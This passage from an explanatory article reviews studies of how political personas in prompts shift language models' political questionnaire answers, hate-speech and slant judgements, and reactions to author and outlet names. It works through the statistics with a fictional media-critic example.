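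Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their high persona share is partly a product of the design, because they wrote the personas to span the political spectrum. They argue that the low model share is not, since a model whose scores stayed the same across personas would have raised it. The fictional example partly supports this: if Model B scored 84 under both strong personas, the model's share would rise to 39 per cent. The result therefore shows that none of the seven models kept its scores steady across personas. But personas this far apart would also obscure a modest difference in the models' default political leanings, so the low share can't show that the models lean the same way.

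The models also responded differently to the same persona. This interaction between model and persona explained a further 8 per cent of the variance on the economic axis and 5 per cent on the society axis, several times as much as the model alone. An operator therefore can't correct a persona's verdicts just by subtracting the model's default lean.

Sakhawat and colleagues appear to have found the reverse, but their prompts contained no personas. The ten prompts differed only in a line before each statement, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition:" or "Give your verdict on the following proposition:". Across the seven models they tested, the choice of model explained over 90 per cent of the variance on every axis they reported. On the economic axis of 8Values, the questionnaire that Bućan and colleagues also used, it explained 98.1 per cent and the prompt 0.4 per cent.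 The lines were near-synonyms and gave the models little reason to change their answers, so most of the variation came from differences between models.

The two results are compatible. Swapping "opinion" for "verdict" in a critic's instruction will probably matter much less than swapping "conservative" for "socialist". Each percentage depends on the range of prompts the researchers chose, so neither describes language models in general.

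### Distance moved and closeness to the target

Dispersion measures how far a model moves, but an operator may care more about where it ends up. Bućan and colleagues measured both for the extreme personas, with the target being the end of the scale that the persona points towards.

| Extreme persona | Distance moved | Distance remaining to target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
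| Socially libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

The models moved further right with the right-wing persona than they moved left with the left-wing one, but they finished closer to the left-wing target. They may seem easier to push right because six of the seven were already left of centre on the economic axis without a persona, so they had less distance to move left. Similarly, if the baseline verdict on the rent item leans towards the tenants, a conservative critic may depart from it further than a progressive one, even if the model follows both instructions equally well.

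The researchers attribute the asymmetry to this uneven starting point. That is convincing for economics, but it explains less of the gap between the libertarian and authoritarian personas. On the questionnaire's liberty and authority axis, the models started near the middle, at about 56 out of 100. The authoritarian persona moved them to about 6, nearly nine-tenths of the way to its end of the scale, while the libertarian persona moved them to about 85, only two-thirds of the way. The models may follow authoritarian instructions more readily, or the authoritarian persona may simply be worded more extremely, and we can't tell which from the scores.

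### Moderate and extreme wording

A moderate version of the conservative critic might read, "You tend to think that rent caps do more harm than good, though some tenants need protection." An extreme version might read, "You hold that every rent cap is theft." (Both mention rent caps to make the contrast plain, which a real instruction should avoid.)

Stronger wording doesn't always move a model further. Five of the seven models in the study by Bućan and colleagues gave less left-wing economic answers under the extreme left persona than under the middle one, and three of those five also moved less overall. The models chose "neutral" for 38 per cent of statements without a persona but only 2 per cent under the extreme left one, so hedging doesn't seem to explain this levelling off, or saturation. Safety training might limit the movement, or the models might have little room left to move. The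 researchers leave the cause open.

Extreme wording also makes different companies' models behave more alike. For each pair of models, the researchers compared which statements shifted most under a given persona. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was between 0.34 and 0.46 for moderate personas and between 0.66 and 0.81 for extreme ones. Part of the rise may be statistical, because small shifts are harder to measure reliably. Even so, three hardline conservative critics built on three companies' models do not give three independent opinions. If they all object to the rent item, it may be because they share one stereotype of a conservative.

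That stereotype can include views the operator never mentioned. In a follow-up, the researchers wrote personas that stated positions on economics and government authority but not on social tradition. The models' society scores still varied by 32 to 62 points across those personas. The right-wing authoritarian persona made every model traditionalist.

The models also had more trouble with unusual combinations of views. When personas named both an economic and a social position, all seven models came closer to left-progressive and right-traditional targets than to left-traditional and right-progressive ones. The questionnaire could explain some of this, since single statements count towards several axes. Still, an operator who wants a religious socialist or a socially liberal landlord should check that the model hasn't produced a more familiar kind of partisan instead.

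### Model size and political labels

Bernardelle and colleagues tested many more personas on smaller and older models. They used 200,000 invented descriptions of people, such as a French filmmaker interested in documentaries about cultural diplomacy. Seven openly available models completed the Political Compass Test as each of these people. Four models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and three had at least 70 billion. The experiment produced more than 260 million answers.

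Most of the personas landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass. The researchers divided the compass into a grid and counted the cells that at least one persona reached. The smaller models covered 14 to 35 per cent of the grid and the larger ones 37 to 49 per cent. Coverage also rose with size within the same model family, from 35 to 49 per cent for Llama 3.1 and from 14 to 37 per cent for Qwen2.5. But a single odd persona can fill a cell, so coverage is a poor measure of how far a typical one moves. The personas' average distance from their shared centre rose with size for Qwen2.5 and fell slightly for Llama 3.1, from 1.52 to 1.45 points.

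Next, the researchers added the words "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" to every description. The table gives the average shift on the economic axis, then the social axis. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authority.

| Model | "Left-libertarian" | "Right-authoritarian" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.68, −1.25 | +1.42, +2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74, −0.95 | +4.52, +3.71 |
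| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.83, −0.40 | +1.59, +1.36 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.12, −1.09 | +1.82, +1.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02, −1.90 | +4.67, +7.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.90, −1.89 | +5.20, +6.87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.77, −2.35 | +5.55, +6.88 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, usually further than the left-libertarian label did. The models' starting positions probably again explain some of this difference. A small check with GPT-5.1 and 100 personas showed a similar pattern.

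The starting point can't explain why three of the four small models moved to the economic right when the label said "left". Qwen2.5 7B even moved further right under "left-libertarian" than under "right-authoritarian". These models may have responded more to "libertarian", which in American usage suggests free markets, than to "left", but Bernardelle and colleagues didn't test this. An operator who runs a small model should check that a persona moves it in the intended direction, as it did for all three larger models.

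A persona description can move a model's answers left or right even without a political label. Personas connected with history tended to answer to the left of a model's average, and those connected with business to the right. One of the statements behind this gap was "Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold", which is close to the subject of the rent item. The hardware shop in Tom Hale's biography could therefore affect his verdict on rent control as much as the words "right-leaning" do. Some of the original descriptions mentioned politics, so occupation may not explain the whole pattern.

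All of these experiments measure agreement with political statements. A persona may move verdicts on articles by a different amount.

### Does it help to call the critic an expert?

Operators often add a professional title, as in "You are an expert media critic", in the hope of better judgement, but the older evidence gives little support for this. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles, such as lawyer and mother, on 2,410 factual questions with models from four families. None of the roles made the models significantly more accurate than using no role. Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results would have raised accuracy a good deal, but the researchers' methods for predicting that role often did no better than chance.

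Newer results are mixed. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, an expert persona helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, did more damage. They lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case, which is a reason to leave "Tom Hale" out of the biography.

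*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found a more consistent loss of accuracy. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 per cent with a minimal expert persona and 66.3 per cent with a long one. Expert personas did improve the format and tone of written answers. The difference from the 2025 results may come from the choice of models or how the researchers wrote the personas.

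An expert title can also make an answer look better than it is. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open questions with and without expert roles, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. When the system picked a suitable expert for each question, the grade for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, but clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy from 4.05 to 4.01. If media criticism works the same way, an "expert" critic's account of the rent item would sound more professional but be no more likely to be right.

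None of these four studies tested judgements of media bias, so an operator who wants to use the title should compare the model's labels with and without it. The operator should also test the word "critic", because it may encourage a model to find fault whatever its politics. To isolate the effect of the political persona, the operator should compare "You are a conservative media critic" with "You are a media critic". If the baseline drops the job title as well, a higher detection rate could come from either "conservative" or "critic".

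## Measuring how the persona changes the verdict on the same text

A persona that greatly changes a model's answers to a political questionnaire might not change its verdict on the rent item. An operator can test this by giving the same model the same articles several times, changing only the persona.

The model version, the question and the form of the answer stay fixed. Each article goes into a fresh conversation, since a model that can see its previous verdict may try to stay consistent with it. One run has no persona, and at least two others have personas from opposite sides, described in similar terms and at similar length. The operator then compares the verdicts article by article, because totals can hide a lot. Take two fictional critics who have read the same 100 articles:

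| | Progressive critic flags | Progressive critic passes |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative critic flags | 35 | 15 |
| Conservative critic passes | 15 | 35 |

Both flag 50 articles, so their detection rates are identical. They still disagree about 30 articles, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.4.

The no-persona baseline shows which persona changed the verdicts. If the model flags 60 articles as a conservative critic and 40 as a progressive one, the gap could come from either persona or both. A further run with a politically neutral persona of the same length helps rule out effects of the longer prompt or of role-play itself.

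### Four hundred personas, the same posts

The most detailed comparison of this kind is about hate speech. For *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, researchers had six openly available models judge the same material under hundreds of personas. Like Bernardelle and colleagues, they first had each model take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people. For each model they then chose 400 personas from the corners of the compass, 100 per corner, using this score:

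S = 0.6 × (E / E<sub>max</sub>) + 0.4 × (1 − A / A<sub>max</sub>)

E is the persona's distance from the centre of the compass, and A is its distance from the diagonal that runs through the corner. E<sub>max</sub> and A<sub>max</sub> are the largest values in that quarter of the compass. Personas that are extreme on both axes rank highest. A persona at 6 on the economic axis and 6 on the social axis is 8.5 points from the centre and exactly on the diagonal. A persona at 8 and 2 is 8.2 points from the centre but 4.2 points off the diagonal, so it ranks lower. The researchers chose another 400 personas by economic position alone, 200 from the far left and 200 from the far right.

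This method sorts personas by how a model answers when it plays them, regardless of their descriptions. The libertarian-left examples include a socialist who argues that free trade worsens inequality, but also a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. The method also sorts personas separately for each model, so a difference between two models may come partly from their playing different personas.

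Three text models judged 10,000 posts under the corner personas. Some of the posts were hateful towards groups such as women, Muslims or Black people. Three models that can also read images judged 458 memes in the same way. The text models also judged 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, from communists to conservatives, under the economic personas.

The prompt required the model to say whether the persona would consider the text hate speech, and to reflect the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level to hateful content". The model therefore had to simulate a reader. The accuracy figures, however, compare every persona's answers with one set of labels, as if the model had been applying a common standard. A persona's answers may differ from the labels because the model followed its instructions.

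| Model | Material | Accuracy without a persona | Average accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Posts | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Posts | 0.780 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Posts | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Idefics3 8B | Memes | 0.616 | 0.612 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Memes | 0.638 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Memes | 0.721 | 0.710 |

Adding a persona hardly changed accuracy for five of the six models. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which flagged only 3 to 6 per cent of the memes when it had a persona.

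### What a stable average can hide

A persona can change the kind of errors a model makes while its accuracy stays about the same. The next table compares personas from two corners of the political compass for Llama 3.1 70B. The counts are calculated by applying the published rates to 10,000 posts and rounding to the nearest ten.

| | Authoritarian-right personas | Libertarian-left personas |
|---|---|---|
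| Posts flagged | 3,150 | 3,670 |
| Correct flags | 1,610 | 1,820 |
| False alarms | 1,540 | 1,850 |
| Accuracy | 0.789 | 0.779 |

The libertarian-left personas correctly flagged about 210 more hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 310 more posts that weren't hateful. The two changes nearly cancel out, so accuracy fell by only one percentage point. But a platform that removes whatever the model flags would remove about 520 more posts with these personas.

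In all six models, the libertarian-left personas flagged a larger share of memes than the authoritarian-right ones, by 1 to 5 percentage points. The libertarian-right and authoritarian-left personas followed no consistent order. On Qwen2.5-VL 32B, for example, the libertarian-right personas flagged the fewest memes. A persona's place on the left–right axis alone therefore doesn't predict how strictly it will judge general hate speech.

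The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair of personas. A camp is one corner of the compass for the general posts, and the economic left or right for the political posts.

| Model | General posts: same camp | General posts: different camps | Political posts: same camp | Political posts: different camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.654 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.856 | 0.828 | 0.639 | 0.517 |
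| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.583 | 0.414 |

On general posts, personas from different political camps agreed about as much as personas from the same camp. On political posts, Llama 3.1 70B's kappa was 0.583 within a camp and 0.414 across camps. Given how many posts each camp flagged, these values correspond to the same verdict on roughly 80 of every 100 posts within a camp and 71 across camps.

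The subject of the posts seems to matter more than the size of the model. On the smallest text model, the gap between same-camp and cross-camp agreement was 0.010 for general posts and 0.092 for political ones. On the largest model, the gap for general posts was only 0.038. This comparison is rough because the two sets of posts came with different personas and camps.

Personas in the same camp also disagreed a good deal. On political posts, they agreed least on the largest model, where two left-wing personas would typically disagree on about 20 of every 100 posts. A finding from one conservative persona may therefore depend on which conservative the operator described.

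Kappa can exaggerate disagreement when critics rarely flag anything. On the memes, Qwen2.5-VL 7B had a same-camp kappa of only 0.41, but it scored 0.93 on Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less distorted by lopsided labels. This distortion doesn't explain the gap on political posts, where AC1 for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.583 within camps and 0.401 across them.

### Working out an odds ratio

Agreement scores show that the camps differ but not in which direction. For that, the researchers compared detection rates separately for each group under attack. When the posts attacked liberals, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 0.696 of them under left-wing personas and 0.510 under right-wing ones. The odds of a flag are the share of posts flagged divided by the share passed:

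- Left-wing personas: 0.696 / 0.304 = 2.29
- Right-wing personas: 0.510 / 0.490 = 1.04
- Odds ratio: 2.29 / 1.04 = 2.20

The published figure, which is unaffected by this rounding, is 2.19. It means that the left-wing personas' odds of flagging a post were more than double, although they flagged only 1.36 times as many posts (0.696 / 0.510).

When the posts attacked right-wingers, the same model flagged 0.631 under left-wing personas and 0.759 under right-wing ones:

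- Left-wing personas: 0.631 / 0.369 = 1.71
- Right-wing personas: 0.759 / 0.241 = 3.15
- Odds ratio: 1.71 / 3.15 = 0.54

Ratios below 1 are easier to compare when turned upside down. Since 1 / 0.54 is about 1.84, the right-wing personas had 1.84 times the odds of flagging an attack on right-wingers. The full set of odds ratios, always left divided by right, looks like this:

| Group under attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
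|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

### Stricter overall, or protective of one side?

A persona can change a model's verdicts by moving its general threshold, so that it flags more or fewer posts whoever they attack. The odds ratio would then be about the same in every row. Llama 3.1 8B comes close to this pattern. Its left-wing personas flagged more attacks on conservatives and more attacks on liberals.

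A persona can also make the model flag more attacks on the persona's own side, which would put the odds ratios for left-wing and right-wing personas on opposite sides of 1. Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B both show this reversal.

Most models will show some of each, and a little arithmetic separates them. Take the odds ratio for attacks on left-wingers and the one for attacks on right-wingers. The square root of their product gives the general shift, and the square root of the first divided by the second gives the protective part. For Llama 3.1 70B:

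- General shift: √(2.23 × 0.54) = 1.10
- Protection of one's own side: √(2.23 / 0.54) = 2.03

| Model | General shift | Protection of own side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.93 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.16 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.10 | 2.03 |

A value of 1 means no effect. The small model's left-wing personas were mostly just stricter, while the largest model's personas differed mainly in whom they protected.

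An overall average would confuse a persona's general strictness with its tendency to take a side. Across all 688 posts, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 63 per cent under left-wing personas and 51 per cent under right-wing ones, which makes the left-wing personas look much stricter. But these rates are close to the rates for attacks on the left, so most of the posts must attack the left. With an even mix of attacks on left-wingers and right-wingers, the figures would be about 62 and 59 per cent. Someone testing a media critic therefore needs articles that are unfavourable to each side, plus some balanced ones. If every article were critical of landlords, a conservative critic that objects to everything would look the same as one that objects only to criticism of landlords.

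The political posts are also limited because all of them are labelled "hateful". Every flag on them counts as correct, so the test measures missed attacks but not false alarms. The right-wing personas were the more accurate ones on attacks against right-wingers, but we can't tell from these posts whether they would also treat mild criticism of conservatives as hate. For a media critic, the equivalent error would be to call a fair article biased.

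The researchers suggest that protectiveness grows with model size, but note that differences between model families make this hard to judge. The only direct comparison within a family is between the two Llama models, which played different personas. The 688 posts are also split among seven groups, so the average row in the table of odds ratios is based on fewer than 100 posts.

### Why other studies found a small effect

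Earlier in 2025, three of the same researchers had concluded in *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini, 2025) that political personas hardly affect this kind of judgement. They had Idefics3 judge 1,000 memes or illustrated tweets from each of two collections under 60 personas, 15 from each corner of the political compass. Agreement between personas on the first collection averaged a kappa of 0.863 within a corner and 0.851 between corners, compared with 0.817 and 0.806 on the second.

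They then added an explicit political label to the descriptions of 40 personas from the economic extremes. This made little difference on the first collection. On the second, a modest political divide appeared, with a kappa of 0.859 among right-wing personas and 0.849 among left-wing ones, but 0.807 between the two camps.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When the researchers retested Idefics3 on memes for the later study, they found nearly the same small gap (0.863 against 0.843). The larger gaps came from political posts, which the earlier study didn't isolate, and from larger models, which it didn't use. The earlier study also measured only agreement, so it couldn't have shown whether personas protected their own side.

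The personas may also have had little effect because the model had already learned the correct answers in training. Idefics3 was right about 91 per cent of the first collection in the earlier study but only 61 per cent of the memes in the later one, which left out material that models had probably met in training. But when Civelli and colleagues repeated the comparison on test memes whose labels, as far as they knew, were not public, agreement within and between corners was again almost equal (0.831 and 0.828).

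*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) estimates that personas explain less than 10 per cent of the variance in subjective labelling. The estimate describes people, not models, though it seems to support the same conclusion. Hu and Collier calculated how well facts about human labellers predicted their labels in ten tasks, such as rating toxicity or spotting irony. The facts were mostly demographic, with political or other attitudes included for some tasks. They explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in nine tasks and 10.6 per cent in the tenth, while differences between the texts explained up to about 70 per cent.

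The estimate is therefore a guide to how much a realistic persona should change a model's labels. If knowing who the labellers are barely helps to predict their labels, a simulated reader whose labels vary widely with its persona is probably a caricature. But how much the labels should change depends on the task. In the same analysis, personal characteristics and attitudes explained 72 per cent of the variance in how Americans voted for president. Hu and Collier also found that giving a model these facts about people improved its predictions most on survey questions where the facts predicted people's answers well. Judging news about a bitter conflict may be more like voting than like labelling irony, given how far apart the judgements of pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students were in the hostile media experiment.

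A factor can also have a large odds ratio while explaining only a small share of the variance. For the posts attacking liberals, the two camps' detection rates, 0.696 and 0.510, are each 0.093 from their average of 0.603. If a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the variance due to the camp is 0.093² = 0.0086 and the total variance is 0.603 × 0.397 = 0.239. The camp therefore explains only 3.6 per cent of the variance, even though the odds ratio is 2.19 and switching camps would change the total by about 19 flags per 100 posts. Most of the remaining variance comes from differences between posts and between personas in the same camp.

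A persona can influence answers to a questionnaire much more. A statement such as "Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold" contains hardly any evidence about whether to agree with it, so the model has to rely on the persona or on its default lean. That is how personas could explain around 90 per cent of the variance in the experiments by Bućan and colleagues. A post full of slurs, by contrast, contains most of the evidence needed to judge it. The persona has more influence when the text is open to different readings, as many of the political posts evidently were.

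Newer models show a similar contrast. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families with many rewordings of each prompt. The larger models' questionnaire answers differed clearly between personas. But in hate-speech detection, the persona mattered less than the size of the model and the group under attack.

### Endorsing persuasive tweets and news

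Hate-speech labels are only an approximate substitute for verdicts on slant. Judging hate speech means deciding whether a text attacks a group, while judging slant means deciding whether it favours a side, and which one. An article can also be slanted by what it omits, without containing any hostile words. A persona may change verdicts on slant more than it changes hate-speech labels, but this is a guess.

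*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer to media criticism. It tested six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of each set used one of four persuasion techniques (slogans, name-calling, loaded language, or appeals to fear or prejudice), and the other half used none. Each model answered as a "typical", left-leaning or right-leaning social media user, and rated how likely it was to endorse the text, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely).

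| Text | Typical user | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without persuasion techniques | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| Tweets with them | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 |
| News without them | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| News with them | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 |

The personas' scores were almost equal on plain tweets and a full point apart on persuasive ones. In news, persuasion techniques widened the gap from about a quarter of a point to half a point. The right-leaning persona raised endorsement of persuasive news most on subjects such as border security and immigration arrests, and less on a disease outbreak or protests in London.

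The first row of the table shows why a test needs both a baseline and an opposite persona. Compared with the typical user, the right-leaning persona raised endorsement of plain tweets by half a point, and the left-leaning persona raised it by nearly as much. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from having any partisan identity. Without the left-leaning persona, we might have attributed the increase to right-wing politics.

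The persuasive texts may differ from the plain ones in what they argue as well as how they argue it, and the averages don't separate the two. The same pattern would appear if more of the persuasive tweets took positions that the models associate with the right, so the result doesn't show that right-leaning personas like propaganda itself. Antelmi and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt changed the exact ratings somewhat, although the main patterns held.

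Endorsing a text is also different from judging whether it is biased. A conservative reader could endorse an angry column about rent caps while admitting that it is one-sided, or reject the rent item while finding it fair. An operator can't use these scores to estimate how often a conservative critic would call an article slanted.

### Tests on news outlets

There seems to be no published test in which models given opposed political personas rate the slant of the same full news articles. The nearest test is about the credibility of outlets. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine models the web addresses of news sources and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1. For 2,683 sources with a known partisan audience in the US, they ran the test first with no role and then with a line in the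 system prompt telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican.

To measure the tilt, the researchers subtracted a rating based on human experts' assessments from each model's rating, then compared the differences for sources popular with Democrats and sources popular with Republicans. Without the subtraction, a model that simply agreed with the experts would look biased to the left, because the left-leaning sources in the data tended to have higher expert ratings.

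Without a role, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sources. All nine favoured right-leaning sources when given the Republican role, and all but OpenAI's o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones when given the Democratic role. The Independent role removed the measurable tilt in five models and left a milder one in the other four, and the ratings it produced matched the experts' better than the default ratings did. Because the Independent role also changed the ratings, a centrist persona can't serve as the no-persona baseline.

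The added line is about as short as a persona can be, and it shifted ratings of real news organisations in the expected direction almost every time. But the models saw no articles. They had only a web address and what they had learned about the outlet in training, so the persona changed how they rated the outlet's reputation. Yang and Menczer note that access to the pages might improve the ratings. It might also weaken the persona's effect, because the models could then base their ratings partly on the text, but a model that sees the outlet's name above an article could still be rating its reputation.

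## Hiding names before the text is judged

News articles and posts usually come with names, such as those of an outlet, an author or a party. When a model playing a conservative critic rejects a left-wing leader's post, it may be responding to the argument or only to the name. Comparing its verdicts on different politicians' posts can't show which, because the politicians also say different things.

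A crossed design can separate the effect of the name from the effect of the text. The operator first removes the name from every text, which is called blinding. The operator then shows the model each text with no name and under each of several names, including those of people who didn't write it. In this fictional example, a conservative persona rates two posts from −1 (reject) to 1 (support).

| | No name | Left-wing leader's name | Right-wing leader's name |
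|---|---|---|---|
| Post in favour of a rent cap | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Post against a rent cap | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each row has the same text, so any difference within a row comes from the name. If the operator had shown each post only under its likely author's name, the scores would have been −0.5 and 0.6, a gap of 1.1. The table shows that the content accounts for 0.8 of that gap and the left-wing leader's name for 0.3.

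### The same posts under three Spanish leaders' names

Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, ahead of Spain's general election of 29 November 2026. They collected posts on X by Socialist prime minister Pedro Sánchez, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right People's Party, and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right Vox. They kept 1,075 about the economy, household costs, immigration and corruption, and replaced the names of the three leaders and their parties with placeholders.

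One model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, judged the posts as 791 different personas. Each persona had a short biography and a set of cultural or moral values, but no political label. For each topic, 300 personas judged every post four times, once with no author named and once under each leader's name. This produced 322,470 complete sets of four verdicts. A verdict of support counted as 1, neutral as 0 and reject as −1.

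Without a name, the average verdict was 0.24. Adding Sánchez's or Feijóo's name lowered it by 0.10, and adding Abascal's lowered it by 0.19. Most verdicts didn't change. With Abascal's name, 25 per cent became less supportive and 10 per cent more supportive.

The averages for Sánchez and Feijóo are equal, even though the personas reacted to the two politicians in opposite ways. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each persona to place itself on a scale from 1 (furthest left) to 10 (furthest right). They used the answers to sort the personas into three groups, but never included the answers in the prompt for judging posts.

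| Personas | Sánchez's name | Feijóo's name | Abascal's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (1–4) | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
| Centre (5–6) | −0.123 | −0.121 | −0.195 |
| Right (7–10) | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |

We can measure how far the reaction to names depends on the persona by comparing two leaders across two groups:

- Left personas, Sánchez minus Abascal: −0.047 − (−0.288) = 0.241
- Right personas, Sánchez minus Abascal: −0.129 − (−0.072) = −0.057
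- Difference between the groups: 0.241 − (−0.057) = 0.298

This difference is larger than the average effect of any single name. The model therefore inferred political loyalties from biographies and values alone, and judged identical text differently because of them.

On the economy, household costs and immigration, a rival leader's name usually reduced a persona's support, while the name of the leader closest to the persona made little or no difference. The clearest gain was only 0.04, from Sánchez's name among left personas on the economy.

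Corruption was the exception, because all three groups marked down all three leaders. Left personas took off 0.338 for Sánchez's name, about as much as for Feijóo's (0.329). One possible reason is that many posts did not fit the name attached to them, such as a post attacking Sánchez's government under Sánchez's own name. A keyword check flagged 77 per cent of the corruption posts as implausible under at least one leader, compared with 46 per cent of all posts. But right personas also took off 0.235 for Feijóo's name, although he had written nearly half of the corruption posts. The researchers suggest that a signed post may look like a partisan act.

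Implausible pairings probably inflated the overall results too. The average penalty was 0.15 to 0.23 for pairings that the keyword check flagged, depending on the type of persona. Showing the true author's name also lowered support, but only by 0.07 to 0.09 on average. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different posts.

The experiment had no run without a persona, so it can't show how much of Abascal's larger penalty comes from the model's own view of him. It also used only one fairly small model.

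### The comparison with 48 opinion surveys

Yeste and colleagues also checked whether the personas ranked the leaders as Spaniards do. Spain's Centre for Sociological Research runs a monthly survey, or barometer, in which people rate each leader from 1 to 10 and place themselves on the same left–right scale. The researchers used 48 barometers from April 2022 to October 2026, with 175,764 usable respondents. The last two columns below show how many barometers matched the personas' order.

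| Group | Personas' order, best to worst | To December 2024 | From January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Sánchez, Feijóo, Abascal | 28 of 28 | 20 of 20 |
| Centre | Feijóo, Sánchez, Abascal | 28 of 28 | 11 of 20 |
| Right | Feijóo, Abascal, Sánchez | 28 of 28 | 4 of 20 |

The match weakened because public opinion changed. From 2025, right-leaning respondents rated Abascal above Feijóo in 16 of the 20 barometers, while the right-leaning personas still preferred Feijóo. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024, so its information about the Spanish right may have been out of date. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. An operator who tests a persona once and keeps the instruction fixed could still end up with a critic whose reactions to politicians are out of date.

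Matching the order of three leaders is also an easy test. There are only six possible orders, and someone who knew roughly where each leader stood could guess most of the table. The gaps can't be compared directly, since survey respondents rated leaders and the personas judged posts. Still, centrist respondents rated Feijóo 1.06 points above Sánchez, while the centrist personas hardly distinguished between the two names.

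### Outlet names without a persona

Names also affect models that have no political persona. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, had models label news articles as left, centre or right. Each model labelled each article once with no outlet name and once under each of nine names, three each from the left, centre and right. The names included The Guardian, BBC News and Breitbart News.

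With left, centre and right coded as −1, 0 and 1, the effect of a name is the label with it minus the label without it. Park and Kim summarise these shifts in two scores from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the average size of the shifts, whatever their direction. Coherence is the share of the three outlet groups whose names moved the label as expected, which for centrist outlets means hardly at all. The two scores combine into a measure called source-induced prediction shift, or SIPS:

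SIPS = √[(sensitivity² + coherence²) / 2]

Qwen-2.5 72B had a sensitivity of 0.439 and a coherence of 0.605 on the main set of 4,500 articles, so its SIPS was √[(0.193 + 0.366) / 2] = 0.53, the highest of the six main models. A model that ignored names would score 0.24 instead of 0, because not moving counts as correct for the centrist outlets.

In a second collection, where people had labelled each article individually, outlet names moved the verdict in the expected direction more often when the article wasn't strongly partisan. The rent item isn't strongly partisan either. Invented right-wing titles, such as "Patriot's Chronicle" and "Freedom Sentinel", also moved Qwen's labels to the right, by 0.36 on average, so the model didn't need to know anything about the outlet.

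Park and Kim then tried to correct the effect by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the prompt. For up to ten rounds, GPT-4.1 received the earlier prompts with their scores and proposed better ones. Qwen's prompt grew from 550 to 2,969 characters and became, in effect, a codebook, with instructions to ignore outside knowledge, go through the text sentence by sentence, and mark loaded words and partisan phrases before choosing a label.

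| Model | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Coherence before | Coherence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.439 | 0.385 | 0.605 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.479 | 0.178 | 0.540 | 0.480 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.266 | 0.094 | 0.532 | 0.364 |

Qwen's SIPS fell to 0.28, close to the 0.33 expected of a model that ignores names. Park and Kim conclude that Qwen had become insensitive to names, but its sensitivity score, which would be 0 for such a model, barely fell. The names were still changing Qwen's labels, but no longer in the direction of the outlets' known politics. GPT-4.1 came much closer to ignoring names. An operator who tries a similar correction should therefore check the two scores separately, and also check the accuracy of the labels, since a model that called every article centrist would also appear unaffected by names.

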